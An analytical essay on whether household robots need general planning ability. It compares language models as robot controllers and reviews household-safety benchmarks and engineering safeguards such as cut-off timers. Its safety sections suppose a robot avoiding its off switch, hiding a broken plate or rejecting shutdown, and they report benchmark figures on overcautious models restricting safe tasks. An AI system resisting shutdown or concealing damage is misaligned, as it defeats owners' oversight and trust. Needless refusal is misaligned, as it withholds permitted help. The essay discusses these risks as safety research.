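In September, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested Astra as a supervisor of π0.5 on ten tasks with a two-armed robot. π0.5 supplied 85.6 percent of the movement steps, and Astra generated or corrected the rest. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) reports that the pair succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts (48 percent). The success rate for π0.5 alone, calculated from published results on the same mix of tasks, is 15.67 percent. 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), a Chinese report on the robotics industry, mentions another test in which success rose from 5.83 to 25.83 percent when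 Astra checked the movements proposed by a vision-language-action model.

Astra is a stronger model than those in the July study, but the policies it supervised also had much more room to improve. MolmoAct could already do the standard tasks, so most interference made its performance worse, while π0.5 was failing about five attempts in six. A household robot with well-practised skills would probably gain little from constant supervision, just as choosing steps explicitly gained almost nothing on chores that people had already demonstrated.

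### What each interface leaves to the model

A robot test measures both the model and whatever engineers put between the model and the motors. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied that intermediate layer in *CaP-X*. Twelve language models, most from 2025, wrote programs to control simulated robots in seven tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and handing an object from one arm to the other.

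In the easiest version, the models could call ready-made skills and receive the exact position of every object from the simulator. In the hardest, they had to build those skills from basic functions, such as finding an object in an image or calculating the joint angles for a hand position. Average success fell each time the researchers removed some of this help. A high score in the easiest version therefore shows that a model can put skills in order, but it is little evidence of whether the model could build them.

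Seven of the researchers also wrote programs from the basic functions that succeeded 88.5 percent of the time. No model matched this on its first try, though the people could test and debug their work. Models improved a lot when they could run a program, see what had gone wrong and revise it. An agent that Fu and colleagues built to work this way matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*.

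The coding models did worse when they were shown new camera images after each attempt than when they were shown only the program's text output. They did best when another model described in words what had changed. They apparently had trouble connecting a picture of a failed grasp with the line of code that caused it.

In a more recent test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. The model practiced each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts in new scenes, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

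Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. No model in the July study could even get the same type of humanoid to stand up, so the walking probably relied on a ready-made controller. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored perfectly at playing a given melody on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. But in 90 attempts at housework across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine. Moving one dish from a table to a rack takes less thought than adding on an abacus, so planning is unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

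| Test | What the model had to work out | What engineers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Berman and colleagues, direct control of an arm | Every movement of the hand | Camera images and force readings |
| Berman and colleagues, with MolmoAct | Whether to accept, change or replace a movement | A trained policy that proposes movements |
| *CaP-X*, easiest version | The order of the skills | The skills and exact object positions |
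| *CaP-X*, hardest version | A program that combines basic functions | Functions for finding objects and calculating joint angles |
| Butter-Bench | Where the robot should go and when | A robot vacuum that could drive itself |

### GPT-6 Astra against 40 robot policies

Astra's results on RoboDojo are the best-known evidence that a general-purpose model can control a robot's hands. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, divided into five groups that test different abilities, such as precision, memory and following open-ended instructions.

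In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Astra name target positions for the robot's hands, one movement at a time. A program with no learned parts converted each target into joint movements. Astra saw three camera views but received no depth measurements or object positions. Unlike the other systems, it received a written description of each task and its scoring stages. Astra completed the task in 22.5 percent of 2,100 attempts and ranked above all 40 public robot policies as of September 10. Williams notes that it held the top place only briefly.

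GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, finished 0.9 percent through the same interface. But it had finished a good share of its attempts at BEHAVIOR chores as a planner directing π0.5. The tasks were different, but this suggests that a model can direct a robot usefully even if it can't control the robot's hands.

Success rates by group of tasks show how differently Astra and the learned policies performed:

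| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best public policy overall | GalaxeaVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes and objects | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long-horizon tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |

Astra's lead came from unfamiliar scenes and open-ended instructions. GalaxeaVLA succeeded almost four times as often as Astra on long-horizon tasks, although one might expect a strong planner to do best there. A policy can learn the order of steps in a familiar task from training data, whereas Astra had to complete every grasp without any robot training for the test.

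The two abilities separate even more clearly in individual tasks. In one task, the robot has to answer an opponent's move in mahjong with a matching tile. Zhang and colleagues show an attempt in which Astra chose the correct tile, but Astra never completed the task, while the best learned policy succeeded 90 percent of the time. Astra also failed every attempt at tic-tac-toe, while one policy succeeded 58.7 percent of the time, but this does not mean that the policy is the better strategist. Astra solved 40 percent of the equation tasks, on which no public policy succeeded.

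Tests on real robot arms gave similar results. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on six tasks, with 20 attempts at each and a limit of 40 actions per attempt. The models usually chose the right next step and a suitable way to recover from a failed action, but the weaker ones wasted their actions on bad grasps. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol closed the gripper on nothing 64 and 59 percent of the time, compared with 32 to 39 percent for Astra and two other strong models.

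*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with simple instructions but hard movements, such as turning and shifting an object at the same time. Astra succeeded 11.1 percent of the time. It failed partly because it often didn't anticipate how a movement would affect nearby objects. That kind of foresight spans a second or two and has little to do with planning a chore.

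### Why a correlation can't settle the question

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares 21 language models on robot control and coding. Playground, which evaluates robot policies, found a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two, so models that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots too. Coding is only a rough stand-in for planning, but it requires a model to break a goal into steps and find its own mistakes.

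A shared cause could produce this correlation without any link between the abilities themselves. Suppose each model has a general ability g, which depends on its size, its training data and the skill of the company that made it. With every quantity scaled to have a variance of 1, let

coding = 0.9g + e₁

robot control = 0.9g + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are influences specific to each ability and unrelated to each other or to g. The correlation between coding and robot control is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Yet if somebody removed a model's coding ability and left everything else alone, its robot control would not change. A general factor like g shows that developers have been improving many abilities at once, and companies have good commercial reasons to do that whether or not the abilities depend on each other.

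Two features of the comparison probably raise the figure. Language models often control robots by writing code, so models that code well have an advantage in the test. All 21 systems are language models, so the comparison leaves out vision-language-action models (VLAs), many of which control a robot well but can't write code.

A weak correlation between planning scores and physical skill wouldn't show that planning is unnecessary for physical skill, either. If a robot needed a planning score of 20 to fold laundry, and every tested model scored between 60 and 90, planning scores might not predict folding at all. Researchers would see the need only if they tested a model that scored below 20. To test whether one ability requires the other, they have to change one ability and hold the rest fixed, or find a system that has one without the other.

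The newest models have begun to depart from the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points above what its coding scores predict, and 362 points above after Playground also accounts for general intelligence scores. A 362-point difference corresponds to about eight times the odds of winning a comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 317 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, although the average coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86. Google's models show the opposite pattern. Between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points.

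The robotics company XDOF measured the same jump on real robot arms. 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that success over 16 tasks rose from 19.6 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 percent with its successor two months later. The new model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in 143 attempts.

Playground thinks AI companies have started training their general models specifically for robots, although public results can't confirm this. If so, the recent gains are evidence that physical skill needs its own training. The original Astra is evidence against this, since it controlled robots far better than GPT-5.5 but was not known as a robot model. OpenAI had advertised Astra's 3D modelling and computer control, and practice at placing shapes and clicking on targets may help a model position a gripper.

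### Skill without much sign of planning

*VLM4VLA* (2026) found that vision-language models' general scores were poor predictors of how well they controlled a robot. The study turned a range of these models into robot policies by adding the same small set of parameters to each. Starting from a vision-language model worked better than starting from scratch, but further training on related skills, such as judging depth or answering questions about a scene, didn't reliably help. The part of the network that processes images limited performance more than the language part did.

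*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports a comparison that supports the same conclusion. On 12 BEHAVIOR chores, a policy that started from a general vision-language model reached a Q-score of 0.217. Training the network first to predict movements in a simplified form raised the score to 0.345. Starting from a full policy trained on all 100 chores raised it to 0.485, and full-task success rose from 13 to 40 percent. All three began with whatever planning ability the vision-language model had, so the difference must come from training on movements.

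*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* also reports a 94 percent success rate for the finished policy on RoboTwin, a set of 50 short two-armed tasks. Zhou and colleagues report 76 percent for Astra. The policy had trained for the tasks and Astra had not, so the comparison shows that training on a known set of tasks can help a small policy outperform a far more general model on those tasks. It doesn't show which would adapt better to a new task.

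These policies may still contain some planning ability. A VLA starts as a model that can list the steps of a chore, and training it to output movements doesn't necessarily erase that ability. Replacing the text instruction with a fixed label, as the 2025 BEHAVIOR winner did, prevents anyone from requesting a new plan but leaves most of the network's weights in place. We can't learn what else those weights could do by watching the policy perform familiar chores.

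Researchers could check whether a model's planning ability survives robot training by asking it the same written questions before and after. They could also train a simple classifier on the network's internal activity to predict the subtask after next. Correct predictions might only mean that the network had memorised the usual order, so a further test should block the usual route, for example with a heavy box in front of the cupboard. A robot that clears the box away without having seen this done has probably worked out a new step. Wen and colleagues' policy had trouble with familiar steps in a new order, which suggests that today's policies would often fail this test.

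Distillation, which trains a new network to copy an old one's outputs, could remove leftover planning more convincingly than unlearning, which trains an existing network to lose an ability. After unlearning, a network that has stopped answering planning questions may still be able to plan. A small network trained only to copy a VLA's movements has never learned from web text, so it has had little chance to learn about people or off switches. If it did the chores as well as the original, the original's planning wasn't needed while the robot worked.

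### Planning during development, skill in the home

A planner can also help create a skill policy that then runs without it. Berman and colleagues gave language models up to four hours to train controllers for walking robots. The models wrote the reward and set up the training, but the resulting network could have at most 200,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical VLA. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview produced the best controllers. The better controllers could get the four-legged robot to its feet, but none could do this for the humanoid.

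Zhang and colleagues similarly had Astra write a program that plays the piano with two robot hands. The program sends 45 joint commands 20 times a second, much faster than Astra could respond. Astra improved the program over repeated trials in simulation, and the finished version contains no language model.

A manufacturer could use a frontier language model in the same way to design training, invent practice situations and correct mistakes, then sell a robot whose own network can't plan. This would weaken the case that a useful robot must be able to plan, even if every skilled policy had been trained with a planner's help. The robot could do only the chores the manufacturer had prepared it for, and it could also inherit mistaken goals from the model that designed its rewards.

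### Why companies may combine them anyway

Companies have a strong reason to put a general model in the finished product. Learned policies need demonstrations of each new chore, but Astra attempted the RoboDojo tasks without any. A customer who asks for something unusual will prefer a robot that attempts it. Epoch AI reports that the humanoid maker Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models, and that Elon Musk has described Grok, his company's language model, as the future orchestration layer for Tesla's Optimus robots.

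Commercial interest is also shifting toward general models. According to 虎嗅网, investors in Chinese robotics companies now ask whether a general model could replace a company's product, and OpenAI and ByteDance have been hiring for robotics. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, said in October that robots might tidy a room on command by the end of this year or next. He stands to benefit if that happens, since a general model that anyone can rent would help sell his hardware.

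Small policies are still cheaper and faster. On a set of very hard tasks with real robots, Playground found that the best language model completed one attempt in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115. 虎嗅网 mentions a test in which Astra took four hours and $55 to put a pen in a holder. Zeyu Shen, a robotics researcher at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is too large to run on board a robot and reacts too slowly to sudden changes, so a robot would need a local model in case its internet connection failed. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement.

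These obstacles may not last. Leet and colleagues estimate that the best scores on their tasks doubled about every 54 days between July and October. Playground calculates that if the pace since September holds for another year, the best model would finish nine in ten of the very hard tasks in about three minutes and for $12 each. If progress returned to its slower two-year trend, the model would finish about a quarter of them. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, but a general model would become steadily cheaper to include even on the slower trend.

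A likely compromise is a small policy in the robot for familiar work and a general model on a server for everything else. Astra and π0.5 already divided their work in roughly this way. The household would have a capable planner even if the robot could do most of its movements without one. The planner would take over mainly when something unexpected had gone wrong, which is when Soares expects a general ability to get around obstacles to matter most. A manufacturer could limit the planner's role by requiring a resident's agreement before the server model suggests a remedy, but the robot would sometimes have to wait for an answer.

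## Household safety: which harms come from planning and which from lack of foresight

Planning less reduces some of the dangers a household robot poses, and asking a resident to approve the planner's suggestions makes sense for those. But a robot that plans less is also more likely to start a fire because it didn't predict what would happen to a pan left on the heat.

### Three groups of harm

Some harms occur only if a robot has a future goal. A robot might avoid its off switch to keep working, or hide a broken plate to keep its owner's trust. These goals usually extend beyond the chore, but a robot rewarded for how a room looks at eight o'clock has a reason to keep toys hidden only until then.

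Other harms happen because the robot predicts too little. It leaves a pan on the heat, puts a box down in front of the back door, or sets a cup where the next person to walk past will knock it over. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

A third group of harms has little to do with planning. A robot can crush a finger, fall on a child or show a remote operator the inside of a bedroom. Perlo and colleagues point out that, unlike a fixed security camera, a robot carries its cameras and microphones around the home. Less planning can make the privacy problem worse, because an operator has to watch for longer if the robot can't choose its own steps.

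| Harm | Usual cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shutdown, hiding damage | A goal that outlasts the moment, and often the chore | Bounded goals and inspection |
| Pan left on the heat, blocked exit, cup near an edge | A consequence the robot didn't predict | Prediction, or a rule or device that replaces it |
| Crushed fingers, falls | Force, weight, poor balance or faulty parts | Lighter arms, force limits and better hardware |
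| Loss of privacy | Cameras, stored recordings and remote control | Processing images on the robot and restricting operators' access |

The same kind of accident can have causes in different rows. A cup may smash because the robot held it badly or because it put the cup too near the edge, so we can't tell from a count of broken cups how much foresight would help.

### Damage during BEHAVIOR chores

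The official BEHAVIOR score depends only on how things end up. A robot can drop a food mixer, pick it up, put it in the cupboard and get full credit. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, corrected for this on 20 chores, using the two best policies from the 2025 contest. Their safety score is

sQ = (1/N) Σ gᵢpᵢhᵢ

where N is the number of goal conditions and gᵢ is 1 if the robot met condition i. The other two factors become 0 if the robot left an object such as a kettle tilted by more than 30 degrees (pᵢ), or dropped or mishandled something fragile, electrical or full (hᵢ). Suppose the robot puts three appliances in a cupboard but drops one of them on the way and leaves the door open. It gets 0.75 under the official rules and 0.50 under these.

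The winner's average fell from 0.256 to 0.239 and the runner-up's from 0.192 to 0.173. These reductions are small partly because the robots often failed before they were holding anything they could drop. The winner still had at least one violation involving a target object in 17 of the 20 chores. More capable robots could do more damage because they handle more objects, and the best 2026 entries finish far more chores.

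A second score also covers things the robot uses along the way, such as a chopping board. The robot loses credit if one of these falls or moves more than 10 centimetres. The winner scored 0.356 and would have scored 0.395 if all these objects had stayed in place.

Eight robotics experts also watched 500 recordings of the winner. Failed grasps were the most common problem, and the robot often hit furniture or containers it wasn't handling. Avoiding most of these accidents would take better depth perception and a second or two of look-ahead. In another failure, the robot put a chicken on the shoe rack because it had confused two chores.

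Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, measure damage more directly. Every simulated object starts with a health of 100 and loses some of it to excessive force, heat or liquid. For force, the loss at each moment is

d = Λ · max(load − threshold, 0)

where the load combines impacts with steady pressure, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up. An egg has a low threshold and a high Λ. NVIDIA's GR00T, a vision-language-action model, opened a microwave door in 92 percent of attempts but did so without damage in only 4 percent. For turning on a stove, the figures were 88 and 8 percent. People set the thresholds by hand, so the exact rates depend on how fragile they assumed a microwave to be.

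Other tests found smaller gaps between success and safety. *SafeCasa* (2026) covers simulated kitchen work. In one part of its data, annotators labelled 186 of 553 successful attempts unsafe. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) includes a trial in which a real robot arm put groceries in a box. In 4 of the 26 successes, the item slipped or dropped too early but still landed in the box.

Balaji and colleagues then reduced the damage without adding a planner. They removed every training demonstration in which any object's health had fallen below 95 and trained a new policy on the rest. On a real arm, the old and new policies each made 20 attempts at shelving a cereal box or pouring water near a laptop. Unsafe behaviour fell from 75 to 15 percent of attempts, while task completion stayed about the same (70 and 75 percent). The new policy didn't have to predict that a bottle would topple, because the simulator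 had already identified which movements toppled it.

### Do better planners notice more hazards?

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as planners in 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. The models chose from 18 ready-made skills, so errors in physical control couldn't affect the result. For each risk, the simulator checks a safety condition at a specified time. For example, the robot has to wipe a stained plate before putting an apple on it, and turn the stove off after using it. A check only at the end of the task wouldn't catch a robot that wiped the plate after putting the apple on it.

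GPT-4o finished 81.3 percent of the tasks, but finished only 33.8 percent of them safely. It met 81.5 percent of the safety conditions that apply after a risky action and 16.7 percent of those that apply before one. This difference suggests that much of the problem is failing to notice hazards rather than failing to plan. A model needs only a record of having turned on a stove to turn it off later, but it has to see a bottle of oil near the burner and predict a fire to move the bottle before turning the stove on.

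When Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o which conditions to satisfy, it met 91 percent of them. Having it list possible hazards before planning was less useful, as its safe completions stayed at 33.8 percent and its total completions fell to 53.8 percent. Listing hazards helped Gemini 2.5 Pro more, raising its safe completions from 42.5 to 52.5 percent while its total completions fell only slightly.

An older benchmark, SafeAgentBench, tests whether a planner will refuse a dangerous request. It has 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous. Planners rejected only 5 to 10 percent of the hazardous instructions, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

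*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind safety benchmark that draws on injury reports from American hospitals. Three leading models picked the most likely injury in a written scene 92.3 percent of the time on average. Smaller models generally did worse, which matters because robots often need a small model that can respond quickly. The best model was right only 74 percent of the time about whether a proposed action would make an injury more or less likely. Models broke physical limits they had to respect, such as the heaviest object a robot could lift, in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. More reasoning time helped models of every size.

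A newer version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026. Parada says it tests whether a planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) is the most recent comparison and includes current models. It tests them on 1,092 tasks based on single images and 540 based on sequences of images, set in homes, workplaces and public places. The model has to identify the hazard and choose a response, such as carrying on, asking a question, taking precautions or calling a person. It must also propose a workable next action. The table shows results for the sequences.

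| Model | Fully correct decisions | Carried on when it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called a person | Restricted a safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 1.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.1% | 23.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 27.4% | 0% | 71.9% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 9.6% | 88.3% | 1.8% |

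The large general models, which are also the best planners, recognise far more hazards than the small ones. But GPT-5.5 did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra, its more capable successor, and RoboBrain did badly although its developers built it to plan for robots. General ability could explain both planning and hazard recognition, as it could explain the correlation between coding and robot control.

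The safety training is better evidence that a small model can learn to recognise many visible hazards without becoming a strong general planner. On single images, it raised the small Qwen model's score from 37.3 to 52.2 percent, close to Astra's 55.8 percent. On sequences, the Qwen model remained far behind Astra and became much too cautious, calling a person in 55.6 percent of the cases it could have fixed itself, up from 7.1 percent.

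A model can also recognise a hazard and still fail to handle it safely. In tasks that needed precautions, when Astra had identified the hazard and the right kind of response, the handling it proposed still failed in 27.1 percent of sequences. The test used AI-generated images, and another model judged most of the answers, so performance in a real kitchen could differ.

### Engineering substitutes for foresight

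Engineers have long used speed and force limits to protect people from machines that predict nothing. A speed limit works because the kinetic energy of a moving arm is ½mv². An arm with a moving mass of 4 kilograms carries 2 joules at 1 metre per second, but only 0.125 joules at 0.25 metres per second. A force limit stops the arm when it presses too hard, whether against a hand or a jammed drawer.

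Limits on collision force make some chores harder. *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024) tested simulated robots that picked up and put down household objects. Allowing at most 1,400 newtons of accumulated collision force lowered their success by 5 to 20 percent, depending on the task.

Other devices prevent a particular sequence of events. An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds. For example, a microwave won't run with its door open. A timeout ends an action after a fixed period. A forbidden zone is an area on the robot's map where it may not go or may not put things down. If the zone covers the floor in front of the back door, even a robot that knows nothing about fires will keep the exit clear.

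A model can also do part of this work. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's planner stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. *EMBGuard* (2026) uses a separate model to judge each planned step before the robot carries it out. Both are more flexible than a fixed rule, but they fail if the model misses the person or the hazard. Stopping isn't always safe, since a humanoid that loses power may fall over, and one that freezes in a doorway may block the way out.

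ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the international safety standard for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It requires manufacturers to assess the hazards, remove what they can through design, add protective measures and tell users about the remaining risks. The protective measures include stopping functions and limits on speed, force and working area. Manufacturers can address a robot's wrong decisions by making them less likely or by limiting the harm they can do.

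Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, argue that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact. They give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler while staying well within its force limit. Their criticism is too strong for ISO 13482, which does address wrong decisions. But the standard sets a general duty to limit the effects of those decisions, without specifying which objects are dangerous to which people.

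### Heating soup with and without a cut-off

Suppose a resident asks the robot to heat half a litre of soup from 20 °C on a hob that delivers 1,000 watts to the pan. If the soup behaves like water, bringing it to the boil takes about 0.5 × 4,190 × 80 ≈ 168,000 joules, or just under three minutes. Boiling it all away takes another 0.5 × 2,260,000 = 1,130,000 joules, or 19 minutes.

Suppose a robot is cooking on the hob when, two minutes in, the doorbell rings and it goes to fetch a parcel. If it then starts another chore, the pan will boil dry about 22 minutes after the hob came on, and the food left in it will begin to burn. A robot with enough foresight would turn the hob off before leaving the kitchen, but one with no foresight could still come back in time if it had stored a note that the hob was on.

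If the hob switches itself off after ten minutes, it will have delivered 600,000 joules, of which 432,000 went into boiling off about 190 millilitres of water. The soup thickens, but the pan doesn't run dry.

A cut-off timer matters even if the robot rarely forgets to turn off the hob. Suppose a million robots heat soup once a day and each leaves the hob on once in 1,000 times. Without a cut-off, 1,000 hobs would be left on every day. If the cut-off fails once in 10,000 times, independently of the robot, one hob would stay on every ten days on average. The timer should therefore be built into the hob, and the robot shouldn't be able to extend it. Otherwise, a robot that wrongly judges the soup to be cold could keep extending the time.

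The cut-off doesn't help if a tea towel touches the burner, because the towel can catch fire within the first minute. It also doesn't help if the robot serves the soup at the edge of the table, within reach of a toddler. Fixed rules could cover both hazards, but a robot that predicts consequences could also catch some that nobody listed.

### Predicting harm without a distant goal

A robot can predict that a pan will burn in 20 minutes without having a goal that extends 20 minutes ahead. The video model built by He and colleagues already separates prediction from goals on a small scale, since it predicts about two seconds ahead and has no goal for what happens after the chore. A soup robot could do something similar over half an hour. It would estimate the chance of serious harm in the next 30 minutes for each action it is considering and discard any action above a fixed limit. From the rest,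 it would choose whichever best gets the soup heated and served, and it would have no goal beyond lunch.

Myopic training could also produce such a filter, provided that the person approving each step objects to leaving a lit hob unattended. How far ahead the robot must predict depends on the hazard. A box in front of the back door may do no harm for years, so no practical forecast will reveal the danger, and a forbidden zone is better protection.

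Designers should make the stop command the one exception to the filter. Otherwise, if someone switches the robot off while the soup is heating, it could reject the shutdown as dangerous because nobody may be left to watch the pan. The cut-off on the hob also helps, because it keeps the pan safe whether or not the robot stays on.
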